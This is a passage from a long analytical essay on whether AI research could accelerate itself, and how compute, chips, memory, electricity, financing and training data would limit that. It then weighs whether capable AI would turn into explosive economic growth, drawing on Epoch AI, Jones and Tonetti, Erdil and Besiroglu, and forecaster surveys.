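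The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only people's work, which is one input to research. If labour has a one-third share, the gain in research is closer to 3 per cent a point. But the threshold is just as uncertain. The paper also cites an estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year. That rate would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

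The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful, but the gain from the next point is what matters now. Whitfill and Cunningham, in a note for METR (2026), call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR later found that AI has sped up Anthropic's research, which makes a stronger feedback loop more likely but does not show that the product has passed 1.

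Even a loop that passed 1 might not stay above it. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts the total cost from 1 to 0.505, so training overall becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves whatever is easy to test, after which the remaining processes limit progress. The acceleration could also be confined to narrow skills, such as optimising code, and leave AI little better at most paid work.

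New methods may also need bigger models to be useful. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which the paper discusses, found that pretraining methods had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If compute stays at 100 units, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it further adds nothing. In that case, automated researchers could discover years' worth of methods but have to wait for more chips to benefit from them. Revenue from better AI could pay for those chips, creating a second feedback loop, but a slower one because factories and data centres take years to build.

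### Data, training time and the last human tasks

Automated researchers would also need training data. Chan and colleagues project that after 2028 internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. Automatic checks have overcome this problem in mathematics and programming, and they can do much the same in AI research, because an agent can change a training method and measure the effect. They can't do so in biology, where experiments have to wait for cells to grow. A shortage of data is therefore a better argument against rapid progress in every field at once than against an intelligence explosion that begins in AI research.

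Training runs also cause delay because they can take three months or more. If each generation has to wait for a full run, the company gets at most four rounds a year. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, or by using some of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. Davidson and Houlden tested the second option. In their example, the pace of progress would double after six doublings of software efficiency instead of five, because one of the six is used to halve the training time. This adjustment barely changes the chance of three years' progress in one year, which rises from 56 per cent to 57 per cent. The result assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, and nobody knows how short they can get.

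People may also continue to do the hardest part of the work. If that part were a tenth of the whole, research could go at most ten times as fast, however many AI systems the company ran. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds this limit to the standard model by separating gains in efficiency, which let AI do more of the tasks it can already do, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do.

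The maximum speed-up therefore rises as AI becomes more capable. If the human share of the work halved every six months, the maximum would rise from tenfold to 160-fold in two years. If that share stuck at 1 per cent, perhaps because nobody could train AI to judge which results to trust, the maximum would be 100-fold. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They know of no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

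## How far computing power can keep growing

AI companies have so far made progress with a growing stock of chips. Since 2020 the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The leading companies can probably stay close to that pace for another two to four years, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. For the pace to continue into the 2030s, the world would have to build chip factories, power lines and data centres much faster than it does now, and investors would have to pay for them.

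### Where the computing power goes

Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion word fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Reinforcement learning adds to this because the model must generate every attempt in full. Each fragment takes about two operations per parameter, so an attempt 20,000 fragments long takes 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. A hundred attempts at each of a million problems would take 4 × 10²³, about a fifteenth of the pretraining total. Long computer tasks might need 300,000 fragments per attempt. For the same number of attempts, reinforcement learning would then take as many operations as pretraining, not counting those needed to adjust the parameters.

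Companies also run many experiments before a final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used nine times as much of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 as final training runs did. Serving customers also takes computing power, since the model has to calculate every answer. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI.

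The companies' own researchers now compete with customers for chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at the prices customers pay. At that rate, their use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so growth this fast cannot last long. But there should be enough chips for a very large automated workforce. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on leading models. Three per cent of the lower figure is about a million agents, the kind of workforce Patel has in mind, though those agents would need other chips for their experiments.

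### Growth in chips and in efficiency

The total computing power of the world's AI chips tripled during 2025. By the end of that year, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that a chip counts as two H100s if it can perform twice as many basic operations per second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025.

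Quarterly sales of AI chips, measured by computing power, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Most of the existing stock of computing power was sold recently, so its growth will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at that rate.

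Software efficiency is growing too. An older Epoch AI analysis of 231 language models found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about threefold a year for running models, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and price competition. Amodei's guess in 2025 was about fourfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that these three figures are close. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a different method and finds somewhat higher rates that are broadly consistent with earlier work.

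*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, gives a far higher estimate. It estimates that once some model has reached a capability, the compute needed to match it falls about 60-fold a year. Later developers can copy the leader's methods or train on its model's outputs, so this figure is a better guide to how fast rivals catch up than to how fast the best models improve.

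The growth in effective compute is the growth in training compute multiplied by the growth in efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, it rises 243-fold (3⁵) in five years.

| What happens to training compute | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recent trend continues | 5-fold | 3,125-fold | About 760,000-fold |
| It slows to the growth rate of new chip sales | 2.5-fold | 98-fold | About 24,000-fold |
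| Spending stays constant and only chips improve | 1.49-fold | 7.3-fold | About 1,800-fold |

The result depends as much on the rate of efficiency gains as on the choice of row. Epoch AI's 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a five-year efficiency gain of about 4,100-fold at the fast end and 20-fold at the slow end. The calculation also treats growth in computing power and growth in efficiency as independent. Researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, so efficiency would probably grow more slowly in the bottom row than in the top one.

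Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, but this source of growth should run out soon. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that, a longer run makes little economic sense, because a rival that started later with better chips and methods could overtake it. Without longer runs, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4) unless companies add chips faster.

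### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip joins a logic die, which does the calculations, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory through a process called advanced packaging. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the dies for AI chips, and three companies make most of the memory. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers took more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but a far smaller share of advanced dies. Designers could once get more packaging and memory by outbidding other buyers, but now that they take nearly all of it, they have to wait for new production lines.

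Memory was perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. By spring 2026 it made up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Rental prices also suggest a shortage. Computing power had usually become about 30 per cent cheaper each year, but in early 2026 its price rose 30 per cent in four months, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that in the third quarter Anthropic secured $5 billion of capacity on short-term deals, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts and were a main reason for its operating loss.

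Chinese developers face a worse shortage because the United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The United States and several allies also restrict the equipment and memory that China would need to make its own. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. That would put the total at about two million H100 equivalents, a tenth of the number sold worldwide. If ability depended only on training compute, and that compute grew fivefold a year, a developer with a tenth as much would be about 17 months behind. Yet the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), from the Chinese company Z.ai, trails the leading closed models by only six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. Published methods and training on American models'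 outputs have probably narrowed the gap. The controls may now have more effect. Chinese companies could previously rent chips in data centres abroad, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply them with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

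The IEA's projection for data-centre power is hard to reconcile with the recent growth in chips. AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025. If that figure was 30, the stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year and chips became 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, AI would need 1.8 times as much power every year, or about 550 gigawatts by the end of 2030. But TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that the IEA expects all data centres to have only about 240 gigawatts by then, with roughly 90 of the 120 added gigawatts going to AI. That would bring AI's capacity to about 120 gigawatts, enough on the same assumptions for about 21 times as much computing as in 2025. Computing would then grow about 1.85-fold a year, well below the recent rate.

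The IEA lowered its projection to allow for shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, so the low figure does not show that electricity itself is the limit. The price of electricity is not a serious obstacle either. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so its owner could afford much higher power prices.

A data centre takes two or three years to build, but a high-voltage line or substation to power it takes about twice as long, according to Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*. Large transformers once took six to twelve months to arrive and now take two to four years. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more capacity than the grids can now support, and the IEA does not expect them to build all of it.

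Companies can avoid waiting for a grid connection by installing gas turbines on site, though turbines are scarce too. The IEA tracked 93 large AI sites whose combined capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and should reach about 50 gigawatts when the sites are complete. An electricity shortage is therefore more likely to slow the leading companies in 2028 or later than in 2027, although it may delay particular sites sooner.

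### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of the money goes on chips and data centres.

Their existing businesses no longer cover these costs. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of cash left after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but were short by $45.2 billion a year later. Microsoft still had cash to spare. The Next Web (2026) cites estimates that the largest companies' capital spending is growing by about 70 per cent a year, while the cash from their operations is growing by about 23 per cent. Investors have filled the gap so far,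 providing $255 billion to five companies by June, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

The main AI developers earn much less than these companies spend, but their sales are growing very fast. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $17 billion and made an operating loss of $0.6 billion (The Standard, *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*), while OpenAI took in $10 billion and lost $10.9 billion (Jin, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*). Their revenues are only roughly comparable because they count sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic's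 quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from more than 140 per cent to about 47 per cent (Gulf News, *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*).

Even that growth would not cover the present rise in computing spending for long. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter, and that spending is quadrupling each year. If that continued, the annual rate would be $160 billion in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion in late 2029. Anthropic has signed computing agreements worth $895 billion, about half of which falls before the end of 2030. That half averages about $105 billion a year, about 2.6 times present spending, so the contracts alone would not sustain even one more year of fourfold growth.

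Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, and lenders have since lent nearly $50 billion for the programme. In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom will cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5 per cent.

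Lenders were therefore willing to bet directly on Anthropic, but only with a small part of the money, and they charged more for it. The deal is good evidence that companies could borrow enough in 2026, but weaker evidence about 2029, when they might need ten times as much and the same few suppliers would have to guarantee it. Shareholders are already more cautious. The four largest spenders lost nearly $900 billion in market value after reporting their third-quarter results.

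### Training data

A shortage of text could make extra chips less useful. If compute grows fivefold each year and a developer divides the increase equally between a larger model and more training text, the amount of text must grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. Over five years that is a 56-fold increase, so a developer now using 10 trillion word fragments would need about 560 trillion. This helps explain why Chan and colleagues expect internet text to fall short after 2028.

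If companies run short of human-written text, they can use their computing power to train models on synthetic text and on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. A shortage of text would therefore change how companies use their chips before it reduced their demand for chips.

### When the leading companies run out of room

The first limit is the supply of chips and memory, and companies already want more than they can buy. The IEA expects shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment to persist in the coming years. The leading developers have grown faster than the supply only because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025.

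Suppose they start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five years, by the end of 2030. After that they can grow no faster than the world's supply. If Google, Meta and others expand just as quickly, they reach that limit sooner.

Keeping up fourfold growth beyond that point would require capital spending to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. Spending would have to rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 per cent of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Money would then replace chips as the main limit towards the end of the decade. The date is uncertain, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*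 says growth in training compute appears set to continue through 2030.

### Why the next few years may carry more weight

If the growth of computing power slows around 2030, superintelligence becomes less likely to arrive in any given year after that. Each large increase in effective compute gives developers another chance to reach it, and these increases now come unusually fast.

Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute has a 10 per cent chance of producing superintelligence. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold and the chance is about 12 per cent a year. If spending instead levels off, chips improve 1.5-fold a year and efficiency only doubles, effective compute grows threefold and the chance falls to about 5 per cent a year. Four years at the faster pace would give about the same total chance, 39 per cent, as ten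 years at the slower one. A legal cap on computing power would lower the yearly chance in a similar way, but sooner.

The 10 per cent figure is invented, and the argument is no reason to think that superintelligence will arrive before the slowdown. If superintelligence needs far more computing power than companies can reach by 2030, the slowdown could delay it by decades. This may be one reason Lifland's forecasts have combined a fairly early median with a tail beyond 2070. Progress would still continue, because even constant spending would keep adding to the stock of chips for years.

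In spring 2026, Todd thought an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Mythos Preview's jump in ability. Such an increase would have brought later progress forward, and Anthropic could not have kept repeating it. METR's later findings at Anthropic ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, which Globaia also reports. If progress can nearly double in speed while compute grows at a steady rate, a slowdown in compute should slow progress less than the example above implies.

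But steady growth in compute still contributed to that progress. Suppose it accounted for half of the old pace of 1, or 0.5. At the new pace of 1.9, it still contributes 0.5 and everything else contributes 1.4. Ending the growth in compute would now slow progress by 26 per cent, rather than by half.

That estimate assumes the other sources of progress would continue unchanged. This is doubtful, because researchers need chips for their experiments and for the AI agents that help them. If half of the 1.4 also depended on growing computing power, the loss would be 63 per cent. How far the yearly chance of superintelligence would fall after 2030 therefore depends on whether automated research can keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. Until 2030, the leading companies will probably have both faster research and rapidly growing computing power, so METR's findings do not weaken the case for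 paying particular attention to the next few years.

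## Whether capability would turn into fast economic growth

Investors could keep paying for ever more computing power in the 2030s only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth. That will depend more on how much essential work AI leaves to people than on how intelligent it becomes. In standard economic models, output could double every few years if AI and robots could do every job. If people kept a tenth of the work, output might rise less than threefold, or it might rise a hundredfold, depending on how well cheap goods can replace scarce ones and how easily workers can change jobs.

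### Labour that can be built

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, doubling every 35 years, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu call growth "explosive" if world output in a year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent. At 30 per cent a year, output doubles every 2.6 years.

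Economists often describe production with an equation such as

output = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers and K is the stock of machines and buildings. A country can build more machines, but it cannot build more workers. Doubling K alone raises output by only 23 per cent (2^0.3), so growth from investment alone soon fades. If AI and robots could do every job, L would also become something that companies build. Doubling both L and K would double output, and the extra output would pay for more of both.

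How fast the economy would grow depends on the cost of an AI worker and the share of output a society saves. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, with technology fixed, growth passes 30 per cent a year if the computing hardware and electricity for one AI worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. For a saving rate of 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate that matching a human brain, at 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have cost about the same at 2023 prices.

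If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000, and an explosion becomes very unlikely at those prices. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years. The calculation fits desk work better than building sites because it leaves out robot bodies. An industrial welding robot cost around $100,000.

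Better technology would add to this growth. For the American economy, the return to research, r, is only about 0.3, too low for research alone to sustain an acceleration. But in a fully automated economy, the AI workers and machines would multiply too. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth then accelerates if doubling both raises output at least 1.6-fold. Output could rise that much even with a fairly severe shortage of land or energy.

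Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE*, simulates these steps together. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, part of which funds further investment and research. The model includes adjustment costs, which make very rapid expansion expensive. Users can change the assumptions, so the model is better suited to comparing scenarios than to producing a single forecast.

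Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI can do nearly all work. They examine nine objections and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But if each objection had an independent 10 per cent chance of preventing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 61 per cent (1 − 0.9⁹). Treating the objections as independent probably overstates the combined chance, because very capable AI would help to overcome several of them at once.

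### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones argues that growth would accelerate much more slowly, because the tasks that are hardest to improve, which economists call weak links, limit total output. In 1986 a failed rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and more powerful engines would not have saved it. Computers have had a similarly limited effect on the economy. Jones points out that an office computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

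Suppose an economy has two equally important halves, and that output is their harmonic mean:

output = 1 / (0.5/X + 0.5/Y)

X and Y are the amounts the two halves produce, and both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes the first half ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. If AI makes that half infinitely productive, output rises only to 2. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first tenfold increase, and superintelligence in the same tasks adds very little. To raise output further, AI has to take over tasks in the other half.

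The harmonic mean corresponds to an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, so tasks replace each other even less easily. The example also assumes that people whose tasks are automated do nothing useful afterwards. Erdil and Besiroglu instead let those people, and the machines they used, move to the remaining tasks. If half of all tasks become free, the other half gets twice as many workers and machines and produces twice as much, so total output quadruples.

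| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 25 per cent | 4 times | 16 times | 1.8 times | 7.2 times |
| 10 per cent | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 1 per cent | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

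Over a few years, the columns that assume nobody changes occupation are probably the better guide, since a programmer who loses their job cannot start work as a nurse next month. Over a few decades, many people would retrain. But extra workers do not help with every weak link, since a five-year drug trial, for example, still takes five years if the hospital doubles its staff.

These figures are total gains, so the annual growth rate depends on how long they take. A tenfold rise works out to 26 per cent a year if it takes ten years and less than 5 per cent a year if it takes fifty.

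Jones and Tonetti apply the idea to the present economy. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs became free and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, so free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent if σ is 0.3, or about 2 per cent if it is 0.5. Cognitive work accounts for perhaps a third. Making it free would raise output by about 19 per cent if σ is 0.3, by 50 per cent if 0.5, and more than threefold if 0.75.

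Jones and Tonetti also simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the automation that American businesses have seen since 1950, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth then exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. They agree that full automation could lead to explosive growth, but expect the last weak links to take decades to disappear.

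The historical data behind these simulations are fragile. Nobody has recorded which tasks people automated in each year since 1950, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT for estimates, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The value of σ is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy, but that range measures how well capital replaces labour. This includes switching tasks from people to machines, so the range probably overstates how well one task can replace another.

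Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the two groups' disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. The expected timing of automation also matters. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation much earlier than Jones does, and mainly for that reason forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Neither of Jones and Tonetti's cases includes the rapid automation of AI research that Patel and Kokotajlo expect. Jones and Tonetti's model shows how hard it is to get explosive growth from partial automation, but it is much less informative about how long full automation will take.

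The dangers of AI may also arrive before its benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one weak link, while an economy has to strengthen nearly all of them before growth accelerates. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a criminal who could hack the financial system with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering.

### The small estimates of 2024

The best-known low estimate is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) places his estimate at the sceptical end of the literature.

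Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of the economy that AI can affect by the cost saving in that share. For example, if AI could profitably do tasks worth 5 per cent of the economy and made them 14 per cent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.7 per cent, or 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. The calculation is sound for small changes, but the result depends entirely on the two inputs.

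Acemoglu based those inputs on the AI of the time and on what he considered realistic adoption. He judged that most of the tasks AI could affect were either worth little or beyond what it could yet do reliably. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), his model separates easy tasks with objectively checkable results from hard tasks that need judgement in context. AI has since become far better at the easy tasks and has made large gains on hard commissioned work, such as freelance projects. The estimate is now a poor guide to the effects of present models, and it was never a forecast of what superintelligence would do.

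Other forecasts from the period were much higher. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got about 0.7 points of extra annual growth. In 2023 Goldman Sachs had forecast 1.5 points, and Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek had forecast 2.8, according to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). The highest of these forecasts was 40 times Acemoglu's, which appeared only a year later.

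### What would still take time

Even a superintelligence would need factories to build robots, and those factories would need machines, steel and power. China's economy has grown by about 10 per cent a year for long periods and by about 15 per cent in its best years. Explosive growth would require the world's stock of machines and buildings to grow at twice that best rate. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is feasible because AI would help with the construction, but no large economy has expanded its stock that fast.

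Energy and land would not run out soon. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and built-up areas cover about 1.5 per cent of habitable land. The slow step is turning these resources into something useful, which takes permits, equipment and construction as well as good designs.

Clinical trials, Kapoor and colleagues' main example, would also stay slow for a while. AI could choose better drugs, so that fewer trials fail. It could perhaps also learn to predict some results from shorter trials, but regulators would need proof that those predictions were reliable before accepting them.

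Governments could restrict AI training or require human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold back growth for decades, because the first country to relax them would gain great wealth and military power. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers took both abroad anyway. That example concerns technology spreading between countries, whereas a rule that a doctor must approve each prescription is easier to enforce, and whole professions would have reason to defend it.

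People may also want other people to do certain work, however good the machines are. Computers play better chess than any human, but spectators still watch human champions. Jones and Tonetti mention kindergarten teaching and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that such preferences cover 5 to 10 per cent of current tasks. With an elasticity of about 0.7 and workers free to move, output could still rise more than a thousandfold. With an elasticity of 0.3 and 10 per cent of tasks kept for people, output would rise 27-fold, or only 2.7-fold if workers did not move. This preference alone probably would not rule out a period of explosive growth, but it could greatly shorten one.

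### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year, somewhat above the 1.7 to 2 per cent in typical official and private forecasts.

The economists surveyed also considered a scenario in which AI makes "rapid" progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today, and robots can work in any home or factory. The economists gave it a 14 per cent chance. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 under this scenario was still only 3.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent. Growth of 3.5 per cent would make the economy 25 per cent larger by 2050 than growth of 2.5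 per cent would.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, the economists said that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take years to build, and that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

Karger and colleagues found that most of their experts' disagreement about AI's long-run economic effects remained when everyone assumed the same capabilities. Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people disagree about these effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. The finding implies that better evidence about when superintelligence will arrive would not settle what it would do to growth.

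A median of 3.5 per cent is low for a world in which machines can do most work at the cost of human labour. Growth that low would require severe weak links or very slow adoption for 20 years after the capability exists. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it unreasonable to give explosive growth less than a 20 per cent chance if AI can do most or all tasks. Their estimate covers the period to 2100, but the two views still differ widely. Economists have good evidence on how slowly past technologies spread, but that evidence doesn't cover a technology that could replace the workers who install it.

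| Whose figure | What it assumes about AI | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Economists in the survey | Their own expectations | 2.5 per cent (United States) |
| Economists in the survey | Rapid progress by 2030 | 3.5 per cent in 2050 (United States) |
| LEAP experts | Rapid progress by 2030 | 5 per cent in 2050 (advanced economies) |
| Jones and Tonetti | All machines improve as fast as computers have | Nearly 10 per cent by 2040 |
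| Anthropic Institute | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 | 15 per cent by 2030 |
| Bayesian Investor | Automation comes earlier than Jones expects | At least 30 per cent by 2040 |

The LEAP figure comes from the panel's tenth wave, in June and July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert also gave a one in ten chance that rapid AI progress would bring growth of at least 10 per cent in advanced economies in 2050. For emerging and developing economies, the median growth forecast was close to 6 per cent, about the rate they reached in the 2000s. Some respondents thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, depriving poorer countries of their usual route out of poverty.

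In scenarios published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) present annual growth of 15 per cent as an extreme case. In their modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. A single year of 15 per cent growth would deliver most of the 19 per cent total gain that Jones and Tonetti expect from making all cognitive work free. One reason for the difference may be that displaced workers in the institute's model look for jobs in other occupations, whereas the 19 per cent calculation assumes they stay idle.

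Professional forecasters have become slightly more optimistic about productivity growth. Their median forecast for the annual rate over the next ten years rose from 1.3 per cent in 2023 to 1.8 per cent in early 2026, according to *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor, 2026). All the surveys predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report on Anthropic.

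Growth figures leave out some of the benefits. LEAP's median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Most people might value ten extra years of life more than faster income growth.

### What interest rates and share prices can show

Real interest rates (rates after inflation) could show whether investors expect explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that could buy an AI worker and recover its cost within a year or two would compete to borrow. Both effects would raise real rates. In a simple version of the theory, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by about one point, so if investors became confident that growth would rise from 2 to 10 per cent, long-term real rates would rise by about eight points.

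The 5.75 per cent interest rate on the loan for Anthropic's chips is a small piece of evidence that lenders did not expect explosive growth during the five-year lease. If they had, they should have asked for much more, since they could soon earn higher returns elsewhere. But Broadcom's guarantee makes the loan unusually safe, and lenders may know no more about AI than the forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated it.

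Share prices are harder to interpret. The prospect of large AI profits raises them, but higher interest rates reduce what investors will pay today for future profits. An AI company could also become very valuable in a slow-growing economy by taking business from others. The recent fall in the share prices of the largest spenders suggests that shareholders doubted those companies would recover their investment, but it is weak evidence of what shareholders expect for the whole economy.

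### The evidence so far

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is a rise in output of about 1.1 per cent over the three months. The figure was revised upward, partly because businesses had invested more in AI.

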